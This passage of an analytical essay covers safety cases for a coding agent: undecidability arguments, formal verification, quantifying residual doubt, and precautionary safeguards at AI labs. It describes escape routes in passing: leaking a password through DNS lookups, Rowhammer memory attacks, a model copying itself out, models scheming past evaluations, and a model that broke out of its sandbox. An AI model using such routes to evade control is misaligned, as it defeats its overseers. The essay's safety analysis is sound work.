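They have also narrowed their claim over time. In an early version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they argued that containment was impossible in principle. The 2021 paper says this only of "total containment" and allows that approximate methods might get the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never to zero. Alfonseca told Synced (2021) that a superintelligence can be controlled in some cases but not all. This matters for a safety claim because the coding company is promising a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 rather than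 zero, and a theorem about checkers that never make a mistake doesn't show that this is impossible.

### What the theorem leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge, published a reply a few weeks later, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that engineers need to predict only the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

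One of the containment paper's examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping. The programs run on Turing machines, which are very simple idealised computers, and their size is the number of internal states. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run for ever but that nobody had proved it. They thought that predicting harm from a superintelligence would be harder still. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops and shows that the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

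The halting problem is still undecidable in general, but people have solved it completely for machines with five states. Even for machines this small, the work took a long time. The list of difficult five-state machines that Alfonseca and colleagues cite dates from 2003. A proof about a particular program may therefore exist but take far too much work to find.

CSER also argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less useful to the coding company, because its agent's job is to write and run new programs. But an agent that can run any program can't necessarily take any action. A spreadsheet with enough memory can in principle carry out any computation, but it can't unlock the front door if nothing connects it to the lock. The containment proof requires a machine that can both compute anything and harm people. The company can let its agent compute anything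 inside a closed environment, and try to prove things about that environment.

Another approach is to make sure that the system always stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, observe that a typical neural network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in theory check all 2^*L* possible inputs. For an input of only 1,000 bits, that is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the question is decidable in theory but not in practice. They therefore suggest a filter, a judge program that inspects each output and replaces bad ones with something harmless. This would guarantee good outputs without anyone having to understand the network, provided someone could write a correct judge.

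An agent weakens this guarantee because it runs the network in a loop. Each pass finishes, but the loop may not, and a judge that approves each output may miss a harmful sequence. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. The coding company could easily do this by limiting session length. The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but in the 2024 text they warn that a system can be misaligned even if the question of its alignment is decidable.

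A checker can also get around Rice's theorem by rejecting whatever it can't verify, so that it never approves a bad program but sometimes rejects a good one. It can reject the program that looks for an unusual even number, without using any number theory, because one line deletes the backups. Many programming languages already work this way, rejecting a program that might add a number to a word even if the faulty line would never be reached. But a checker that rejects everything would also never approve a bad program, so the company would still have to find out how much useful work its own checker blocks.

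Alfonseca and colleagues think that restrictions like these can't work for superintelligence, because people will want to use it on problems such as epidemics and poverty, which need a general program that takes in the whole state of the world. This is their best reply, since restricting a system always makes it somewhat less useful, and competitors may not restrict theirs. The argument is much weaker for an agent that fixes one company's software.

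The older results apply to Turing's idealised machines, which have unlimited memory, whereas real computers have finite memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) tries to close this gap with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. The paper claims that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably" over all finite hardware configurations. But the company has only one configuration, and a checker that rejects whatever it can't verify isn't meant to be complete. The paper also examines whether a certified property will last once a system can modify itself. That seems more relevant here, because the company's safety case assumes that the model stays the same all year, and a proof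 about one version may not hold for the next.

None of this should change the assessors' 10% estimate. Rice's theorem is true whether or not the agent is controllable, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

### Two arguments from Roman Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy (2022) claims in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has shown that people can control advanced AI, and also that they can't, at least not fully. These two claims are easy to confuse.

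Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reports that he found no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable or that it is unsolvable. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. This in effect puts the burden of proof on everyone who assumes that control is possible.

The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled is evidence against control being possible only if someone would probably have found a proof by now. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, doubts this. He thinks clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so we learn little from early failures. There are good reasons to make a developer prove its case, but it shouldn't have to prove that the general problem is solvable. The Wright brothers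 didn't prove that powered flight was possible before they built an aeroplane. A well-supported case for the coding company's own agent would be more useful to its assessors than a theorem about AI in general.

Yampolskiy's other claim, that nobody can control agents like this one, would be knowledge if he could establish it. An assessor who learned of a sound proof should raise the probability that the system is uncontrollable from 10% to nearly 100%. Yampolskiy borrows a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, who noticed that people use "impossible" both for what someone has disproved from stated axioms and for what they can't see any way to do. Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the first sense.

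But his argument is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that if people could control that, they could also control anything simpler. This is right, but simpler systems could still be controllable even if that one isn't. Yampolskiy himself says that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. The coding agent is somewhere between the two, and his argument doesn't show where control stops being possible.

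He also argues that control wouldn't make people safe. He imagines a self-driving car that obeys an order to stop literally, by stopping in the middle of the highway. At the other extreme, a car takes its passenger to the gym without being asked, because it predicts that a workout would be good for her. People can either keep control and possibly give dangerous orders, or give up control to the AI. This is a problem for anyone deciding what kind of AI to build, but the car that stops on the highway is still controllable in the sense used in the company's claim, since it stops when told to.

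Finally, Yampolskiy thinks we can at best hope for AI that is safer but not 100% safe, and that this isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He has a point about ongoing risks, because even a small yearly chance of extinction adds up. But that isn't an objection to accepting a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 for one year when the worst outcome is a very expensive escape.

### What "guaranteed safe AI" would prove

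Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of critical AI systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a proof. The guarantee would have three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

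For the coding agent, the specification might be that no session sends data outside the company's network. The world model would describe the servers, the cables, the firewall and what each program is allowed to do. The verifier would produce a proof that no sequence of actions by the agent gets data past the firewall, and this would not require knowing the agent's goals.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and accept only the top three levels. The lower levels include standard test sets and automated tools that search for inputs that cause failures. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the chance of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the proof. They don't require level 10, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of code can check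 one, so even an untrusted AI could write it.

### Where the doubt goes

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how an imperfect world model weakens a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step. Then

chance that the system really meets the specification ≥ (1 − *ε*)^*n*

If each of the company's 1,000,000 sessions counts as one step and *ε* is 1 in a million, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. To reach the 99.9% the company needs, *ε* must be about 1 in a billion. This is the same figure the company originally needed for the agent, but it now applies to the description of the network. That may still be a great improvement, since engineers understand firewalls much better than they understand language models. But the formula assumes that errors occur by chance at each step, whereas a real mistake,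 such as a forgotten cable, would be present in every session.

The specification can be wrong too. It might forbid connections to outside servers but not mention the system that looks up web addresses. An agent could then hide a password, a few letters at a time, in the addresses it looks up, and the company's own equipment would pass them to outside servers. The proof would still be valid even though the password had leaked. A specification closer to what the company cares about, such as "does nothing irreversible", would avoid this loophole, but nobody knows how to write that in mathematics.

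The physical world can also undermine a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one part of a computer's memory so rapidly that it changes data in a neighbouring part it has no permission to touch. Proofs about software usually don't rule out this attack, because they assume that memory keeps whatever the software stored there.

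Proponents of safety proofs answer that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit so that outsiders can dispute them. They would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a trusted backup if the world stops matching the model. Both are good replies. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately. But an AI could cause harm by understanding a single weakness, while the model behind a safety proof has to cover every way harm could occur.

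### What people have verified

In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines, for a program with about 9,000 lines of code. In 2017 a team at Stanford proved safety properties of experimental neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, for preventing collisions between aircraft. Later tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only narrow claims, such as that no tiny change to a particular photograph will make the network label it differently.

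Each of these systems is much smaller than a large language model, or the claim about it is much narrower than "this agent will not try to escape". Besides size, another difficulty is stating exactly what to prove. The busy beaver proof covered more than 181 million machines, but everyone agreed exactly what it meant for one of them to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that guarantees were very laborious even for fairly simple properties of software. They hoped that AI would take over much of the work. That would make proofs less laborious, but people would still have to work out what to prove.

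The company would therefore do better to start with the equipment around the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest remote kill switches and hardware that stops working after a set time as early goals that might be feasible even if their larger programme fails. These measures directly affect whether overseers can stop an agent, and they don't require a theory of what the agent is thinking.

### What an assessor may write

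An assessor can use Rice's theorem against a claim that is too strong. If the company writes that its scanner correctly identifies every harmful program the agent could produce, she can record that this is false as written, however well the scanner did in tests. The company could replace the claim with "the scanner blocks any program that it cannot verify, including some harmless ones". She can't use the theorem to conclude that the agent is uncontrollable, and the company can't use the lack of an impossibility proof to conclude that control must be achievable.

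A positive proof belongs in the safety case as evidence for one subclaim. With a proof of subclaim 5, on isolation, the company could write, "No session can reach another session or an outside server, provided that the firewall works as its manual describes, the list of connections is complete and the memory can't be altered from outside." Each of these conditions needs its own row in the table, its own evidence and a person responsible for checking it.

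The company wanted each subclaim to have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing. If the assessors think there is a 1% chance that at least one of the conditions is false, the proof alone can't justify a figure below 1%, which is fifty times too high. To lower it, the company would have to send someone to look at the cables, because a more elegant proof would still depend on the same conditions.

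## Stating how much doubt remains

Suppose the coding company finishes its safety case and calculates a 0.1% chance that the agent will do something irreversible during the year, which is exactly the limit. The manager who has to sign will want to know how far to trust that figure, since the people who produced it may have overlooked a cable or misjudged a test. Residual doubt is whatever they still don't know after considering all the available evidence. They can report it as a corrected probability, a range, a set of shares that separates ignorance from evidence, or a verdict in words.

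### Correcting for a flawed argument

A safety case gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility:

overall risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the assessors think the company's case is 95% likely to be sound. If it is flawed, they go back to the 10% risk they started from. The overall risk is then 95% × 0.1% plus 5% × 10%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the limit, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Even if the company improved its safeguards until the calculated risk was zero, the total would still be 0.5%. The company could get the total down to 0.1% by halving the calculated risk and convincing the assessors that its case is 99.5% likely to be sound.

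The 10% is the weakest number here. Some of the company's tests may be good even if its overall argument fails, which would lower the risk. But a serious flaw in the argument might also mean the company was careless elsewhere. Ord and colleagues say this number is generally the hardest to estimate.

Error rates in published science give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws is higher. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Nobody has comparable figures for AI safety cases, but a 5% chance that the argument is flawed doesn't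 look harsh.

An argument can go wrong in its theory, in its model of the particular situation, or in its calculations. In 1954 American physicists who understood the relevant theory tested the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo. Their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The company's description of its network is also a model, and if it leaves out a connection, a second person checking the arithmetic wouldn't notice.

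Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put one such risk, from an American collider, below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw doesn't always mean that the danger was greater.

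*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN's Large Hadron Collider gave an even smaller figure, a probability below 10^−40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. It is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

Extra doubt can lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it raises a very low one. If an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, nearly any other answer would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate of 99%, as it did for the forecaster whose picture of AI was probably wrong.

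Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two doubts cancel out. They apply the formula to their own paper too. Suppose the paper raises the estimate of a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, and there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and the original estimate was right. The combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

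The company can reduce the correction by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument is 95% likely to be sound and they fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the overall risk falls from 0.6% to about 0.12%. But two arguments that use the same list of network connections are not independent.

### Giving a range

The 0.6% depends on two guesses, and the assessors may not want to defend an exact figure for either. Suppose they will say only that the case is between 90% and 99% likely to be sound, and that the risk if it is flawed is between 1% and 20%. The overall risk is then between 0.11% and 2.1%. This range is less precise than 0.6% but more useful to the manager, who can see that the claim fails even on the most favourable guesses.

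Now suppose the company improves its safeguards, and the calculated risk falls to 0.02%. With the same two guesses, the range becomes 0.03% to 2%, which includes the limit, so the manager can't tell whether the agent is safe enough. But she can see that the next step is to check the argument. If reviewers checked it until the assessors were at least 99% sure of it, the top of the range would fall to about 0.2%, while further improvements to the safeguards would hardly lower it.

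Ranges get wider as people combine them, partly because people don't know how the parts are connected. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three subclaims. Depending on the formula, her confidence in the main claim is anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. It is 55% if all three subclaims must hold and their failures never overlap, and 99.7% if any one subclaim would be enough and the doubts about them are independent.

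The assessor shouldn't report her uncertainty as 55% to 99.7%, though, because she can eliminate much of that range by reading the argument and checking whether it needs all three subclaims. If it does, her confidence must be between 55% and 80%, however the failures are linked. That range is still wide because she doesn't know how they are linked.

A range also needs an explanation of what its ends mean. "0.03% to 2%" could mean the lowest and highest figures that anyone on the team believes, or it could mean that the team is 95% sure the true figure lies in between. Writers have a reason to leave this vague and make the range wide, because a wide enough range can never turn out to be wrong. A manager who suspects this can ask which test results would have changed the range.

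### Giving ignorance its own share

If someone is 75% confident that an agent is controllable, she may have a lot of mixed evidence or hardly any. Subjective logic, a method developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, keeps these apart. It divides an opinion into belief (support for the claim), disbelief (support for its opposite) and uncertainty (what the evidence leaves open), which add up to 1. To turn them into a single probability, one also needs a base rate, which is how likely the claim would be without any evidence:

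expected probability = belief + (base rate × uncertainty)

Suppose the assessors' shares for "the agent is controllable" are 0.6 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty. The table shows the probability these shares give at different base rates. The last column shows the most uncertainty the company could have and still reach 99.9% if there were no disbelief.

| Base rate | Treatment of what nobody knows | Expected probability | Most uncertainty allowed |
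|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of it counts against the agent | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | Half counts for the agent, half against | 75% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | It follows the assessors' original estimate | 87% | 1% |
| 1 | All of it counts for the agent | 90% | 100% |

Every row uses the same evidence. The base rate reflects a view about what to assume when evidence is missing, and a reader who sees only "90%" can't tell that a third of it came from such a view. Under the assumption in the last row, a company that had tested nothing could report complete confidence. The neutral position gives the third row because it leaves the prior unchanged where evidence is missing, but someone still has to justify the 0.9.

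One way to set the shares is to count trials. With *r* favourable trials and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual formula gives a belief of *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), a disbelief of *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). The monitor that flagged all 20 staged attempts gets a belief of 0.91 and an uncertainty of 0.09 for flagging the next one. After 3,000 successes, the uncertainty would be below 0.001. But this uncertainty reflects only how few trials there were, and it would shrink just as much if one engineer had staged all 3,000 attempts in the same style.

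Bloomfield and Rushby think methods like this are better for weighing evidence than for assessing the argument built on it. They think evaluators should first decide whether the argument is sound and only then ask how strong it is, whereas these methods try to do both at once. I think the shares are still worth reporting for a single subclaim, because the manager can use them to judge whether more testing might help. If they were 0.75, 0.25 and 0, she would have no reason to expect it to.

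### A verdict in words

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method of searching for defeaters, gives its verdict primarily in words, with numbers as a supplement. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

For the coding agent, the verdict might read: "The evidence does not yet support the claim that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. The monitor may miss attempts unlike the staged ones. Nobody has inspected the network since the list of connections was made. The supplier will update the model in March, and the tests cover only the current version." This is more useful than a figure of 0.6% because a reader can act on each sentence.

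Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts by how much harm they could do. Significant doubts have to be removed or reduced. A minor doubt is tolerable alone but may add up with others, so ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Negligible doubts don't matter even in large numbers. An evaluator can then sign a statement that she understands the system and has looked for doubts, and say what evidence would have proved the claim wrong.

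People interpret verbal descriptions of probability differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American planners were told that it had a "fair chance", and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, different readings of this phrase contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers expressed serious worries in words about how rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on risk figures that were much too low. So a verdict should include at least the numerical limit it refers to, and a number should come with the doubts it leaves out.

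### An attempt to measure confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case about AI-assisted hacking. The claim in that part was that the developer would have its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack appearing. This required staff to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more.

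For illustration, they made up confidence figures of 48% for detection, 81% for revision, 56% for shutdown, and 80% for the assumption that each step would start as soon as the one before it finished. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, and because they total more than 100%, it gives a confidence of zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards and found that for 95% confidence in this one claim, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They think even that would be extremely hard to justify where the evidence depends on predicting what people will do, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable system. The coding company's case also has seven rows, counting the joining argument and the assumption. To reach 99.9% by the same method, the doubt about each row could be no more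 than about 1 in 7,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations but no longer recommend them for general use, partly because confidence falls with every part added, so a thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Their newer method gives more credit when several subclaims guard against the same problem in different ways. But when they reworked the hacking example, they found multiplication correct, because each step depends on the one before. They got 22% rather than 17% only because they left out the 80% assumption.

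The other difficulty was getting figures for the individual parts. Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, playing roles such as economist or futurist. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if they roughly agreed. The final estimate gave more weight to the copies that had changed their answers least.

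As a check, the panel forecast 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were resolved after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's human forecasters' did. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can match outcomes on average without knowing much about any one event. Someone who gave every event a 40% chance would do perfectly on this measure if 40% of them happened.

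The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up. It put seven between 62% and 73%, although they covered problems as different as undisclosed attacks and biased evaluators. The eighth, that models scheme and get past the training meant to reveal their abilities, got 19%. Ten repeats of the procedure gave similar answers. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, and it does let outsiders repeat the work. But 50 copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts, which would help.

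The figures were more useful for deciding what to investigate. Removing a doubt about detection would have raised the overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing one about shutdown would have raised it only to 20%. The doubt about detection also looked easier to investigate, so it made sense to start there. Such a comparison can hold even if all the figures are somewhat too high or too low. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such numbers are good for comparing arguments but shouldn't be treated as the true level of confidence.

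They also ran into a problem that more careful estimates wouldn't solve. Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the risk from each remaining doubt, but there may be no basis for that assessment if the doubt is about whether monitors would notice a kind of attack nobody has seen. They suggest relying more on the ability to recover afterwards, which wouldn't help if the harm were irreversible.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

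When a weather forecaster says she is 95% confident of sun, we can check how often her forecasts at that confidence have been right. Nobody has done this for safety cases. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed method for quantifying confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a method usually offered one example in which its answer looked plausible. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Of 19 whose interviews Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of such methods and one had a positive view.

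Graydon and Holloway also found examples with absurd answers. In one, a system's safety depended on having a complete list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that cutting the confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in the system only from 90% to 86%. Some other methods gave a high score to an argument with nineteen strong subclaims and one very weak one.

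Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids such results. An evaluator would have rejected an argument with a hopeless subclaim before calculating anything, and in the hazard example their formula would give 0.009%. This answers the counterexamples fairly well but not the complaint about validation. They say that the probabilities in one of their worked examples were "plucked from the air".

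Ord and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to check a risk estimate against smaller and more common accidents that it also predicts. The coding company could forecast how many times a month the monitor will miss a harmless rule violation or staff will answer an alert late, and then count how often each happens. A team whose forecasts of small failures were badly wrong would have no grounds for claiming 99.9% confidence about large ones. Good forecasts of small failures wouldn't prove that the team was right about an escape, particularly if an escape would happen in a quite different way.

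The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so they consider these estimates guesses that look like measurements. They think governments need a better justification for restricting people's freedom.

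*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered a similar objection, arguing that when doing nothing is also a choice, people have to use rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. That is a good reason not to wait for perfect figures, but it doesn't show that writing "10%" is better than saying "we don't know, and it could be serious".

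I think the objection is strong against a single precise figure for extinction and much weaker against the figures for the coding agent. The company's claim covers one network for one year, and some parts of it, such as staff response times, have countable records. The assessors' 10% estimate for uncontrollability has no such records behind it, and a report should say so beside the number. Giving a range would also make readers less likely to mistake the estimate for a measurement.

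### Different readers

The engineers need the most detail. They can use the shares for each subclaim and the list of open defeaters because they are the ones who can look for the missing connection. They cannot tell from a single overall probability what to work on.

The manager needs to see the corrected risk beside the limit, preferably as a range, with a sentence explaining what accounts for most of the range's width. Barrett and colleagues would give executives a diagram showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how much outside experts agree and any numerical confidence level. They would also test the diagram on readers, since a clear diagram can still mislead. They recommend stating the chance that the harm will happen, because patients accept a drug more readily when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. "A 1 in 170 chance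 of an escape this year" is therefore better than "99.4% safe".

A regulator or outside reviewer needs to be able to redo the calculation, so the report should give the risk if the argument is sound, the chance that it is flawed, the risk if it is flawed, and any base rate used. For the public, a short verdict in words is probably best, with the limit stated as a number and the most serious open doubts listed below. Bloomfield and Rushby list failure to explain claims to the public among the three main ways AI assurance might go wrong.

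## Deciding what to do while the question is open, and when to reverse it

The manager has read the assessors' findings and still doesn't know whether the agent is controllable. She has to decide anyway, because postponing the decision means another year without the agent.

Even if not knowing is neutral evidence, it need not lead to a neutral decision, such as running half the sessions. A walker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom may have no evidence about whether it is poisonous, but she should still leave it alone, because eating a poisonous one could destroy her liver, while leaving an edible one only means missing a side dish.

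The usual rule compares the average loss with the benefit:

run the agent only if *p* × *L* < *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent does something irreversible during the year, *L* is the loss if it does, and *B* is the benefit of a year's use. The company's figure for the loss, $1 billion, is 1,000 times its figure for the benefit, $1 million, so the limit on *p* is again 0.1%. The assessors' overall estimate of *p* was about 0.6%, which means an average loss of about $6 million for a benefit of $1 million, so the agent doesn't run.

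The loss has to include what people outside the company would suffer. A firm worth $100 million can't itself lose $1 billion, so a manager who counted only her shareholders' money would set *L* at 100. She would then accept a 1% risk and leave strangers to bear most of the damage.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) applies similar reasoning to research. Researchers can wrongly reject a way of aligning AI, which delays a benefit, or wrongly trust one, which could be catastrophic. Worley therefore suggests that when researchers have to assume something they can't check, they should choose the assumption that does the least harm if it is false. But when the question is whether advanced AI will have a mind, Worley recommends the assumption with the greater risk of misplaced trust, because the methods that fit the safer assumption probably wouldn't work.

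### What a test is worth

Suppose the assessors narrow the question to two possibilities they consider equally likely. If the supplier trained the model as it claims, the risk for the year is 0.01%, and if it didn't, the risk is 1%. The average risk is about 0.5%, which makes the average loss about five times the benefit. The company therefore shouldn't run the agent, even though there is an even chance that it is ten times safer than it needs to be.

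Suppose a test could show for certain which risk is the real one. If it is 0.01%, the company runs the agent and gains 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it is 1%, the company leaves the agent off and gains nothing. The average gain is 0.45, or $450,000, which is the most the company should pay for the test.

A less reliable test is worth much less. In this table, the test always passes the safer kind of agent but catches only some of the riskier kind.

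| Riskier agents that the test catches | Risk after a clean result | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | $0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | $0 |
| 95% | 0.06% | $225,000 |
| 99% | 0.02% | $405,000 |
| 100% | 0.01% | $450,000 |

A clean result from a test that catches 90% of the riskier agents lowers the risk to a fifth of what it was. But this only brings the risk down to the limit, where the company gains nothing on average by running the agent. Before paying for a test, the manager should ask which result would change her decision. If none would, she can save the money.

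### When waiting is worth it

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a developer deciding whether to build on wild land. If she waits, she can still build next year, but once she builds, she can never restore the land. They showed that when she expects to learn more about the land's value, she should give extra weight to waiting, even if building now looks slightly better on average.

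The coding company could be in the same position. Suppose its risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.15%. The average is 0.08%, so the rule allows the company to start today, with an average gain of 0.2. If three months of testing would show which risk is the real one, the company could wait and start only if it was 0.01%. The remaining nine months would bring three-quarters of the benefit and three-quarters of the risk, so the average gain would be about 0.34, before the cost of testing. Waiting is better, even though the rule allows a start today.

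If nobody learned anything in those three months, the average gain would drop to 0.15, and the company should have started at once. If the possible harm were reversible, the company could learn by running the agent and stopping at the first sign of trouble. So irreversibility is a good reason to wait only when somebody is using the time to find out more.

### What developers did when they could not rule out danger

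According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is precautionary treatment, which means applying the safeguards meant for a dangerous system because nobody can rule out the danger.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model needed them. It had released all its earlier models under level 2. Its policy required a higher level if a model had reached a danger threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic explained in a longer report that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need for level 3.

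The new safeguards were fairly narrow. Filters blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic didn't design them to stop someone looking up the formula for sarin. More than 100 security controls protected the model against theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure computers. If a model takes up a terabyte and the limit is a megabyte per second, copying it out takes more than 11 days. Anthropic was thinking of human thieves, but a model trying to copy itself would face the same limit.

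Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if later tests cleared the model, but that proved difficult. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial but learned very little by waiting for it. The results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

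OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a browser and other tools. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) couldn't say for sure that the system could do this, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and passing some to experts for review. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

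The doubt about Astra's hacking ability didn't last as long. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent.

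By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra could hack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, broken out of its sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. Settling the question took 25 days, whereas the biology question was still open after many months. Hacking ability was quicker to establish because a break-in on a test machine proves it, with no need to grow anything in a laboratory. OpenAI then planned to release Astra in stages, giving the most advanced hacking tools first to a small group of testers.

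If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have worked under weaker controls for those 25 days. The precaution would have been just as reasonable if the tests had cleared Astra, because OpenAI had to decide before it had the results.

### Whether anyone has applied the rule to control

All these ratings concerned what a model could do, but a model that can break into a browser may still stop whenever its overseers tell it to. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's July 2025 release, reports that the company said nothing about misalignment in that system.

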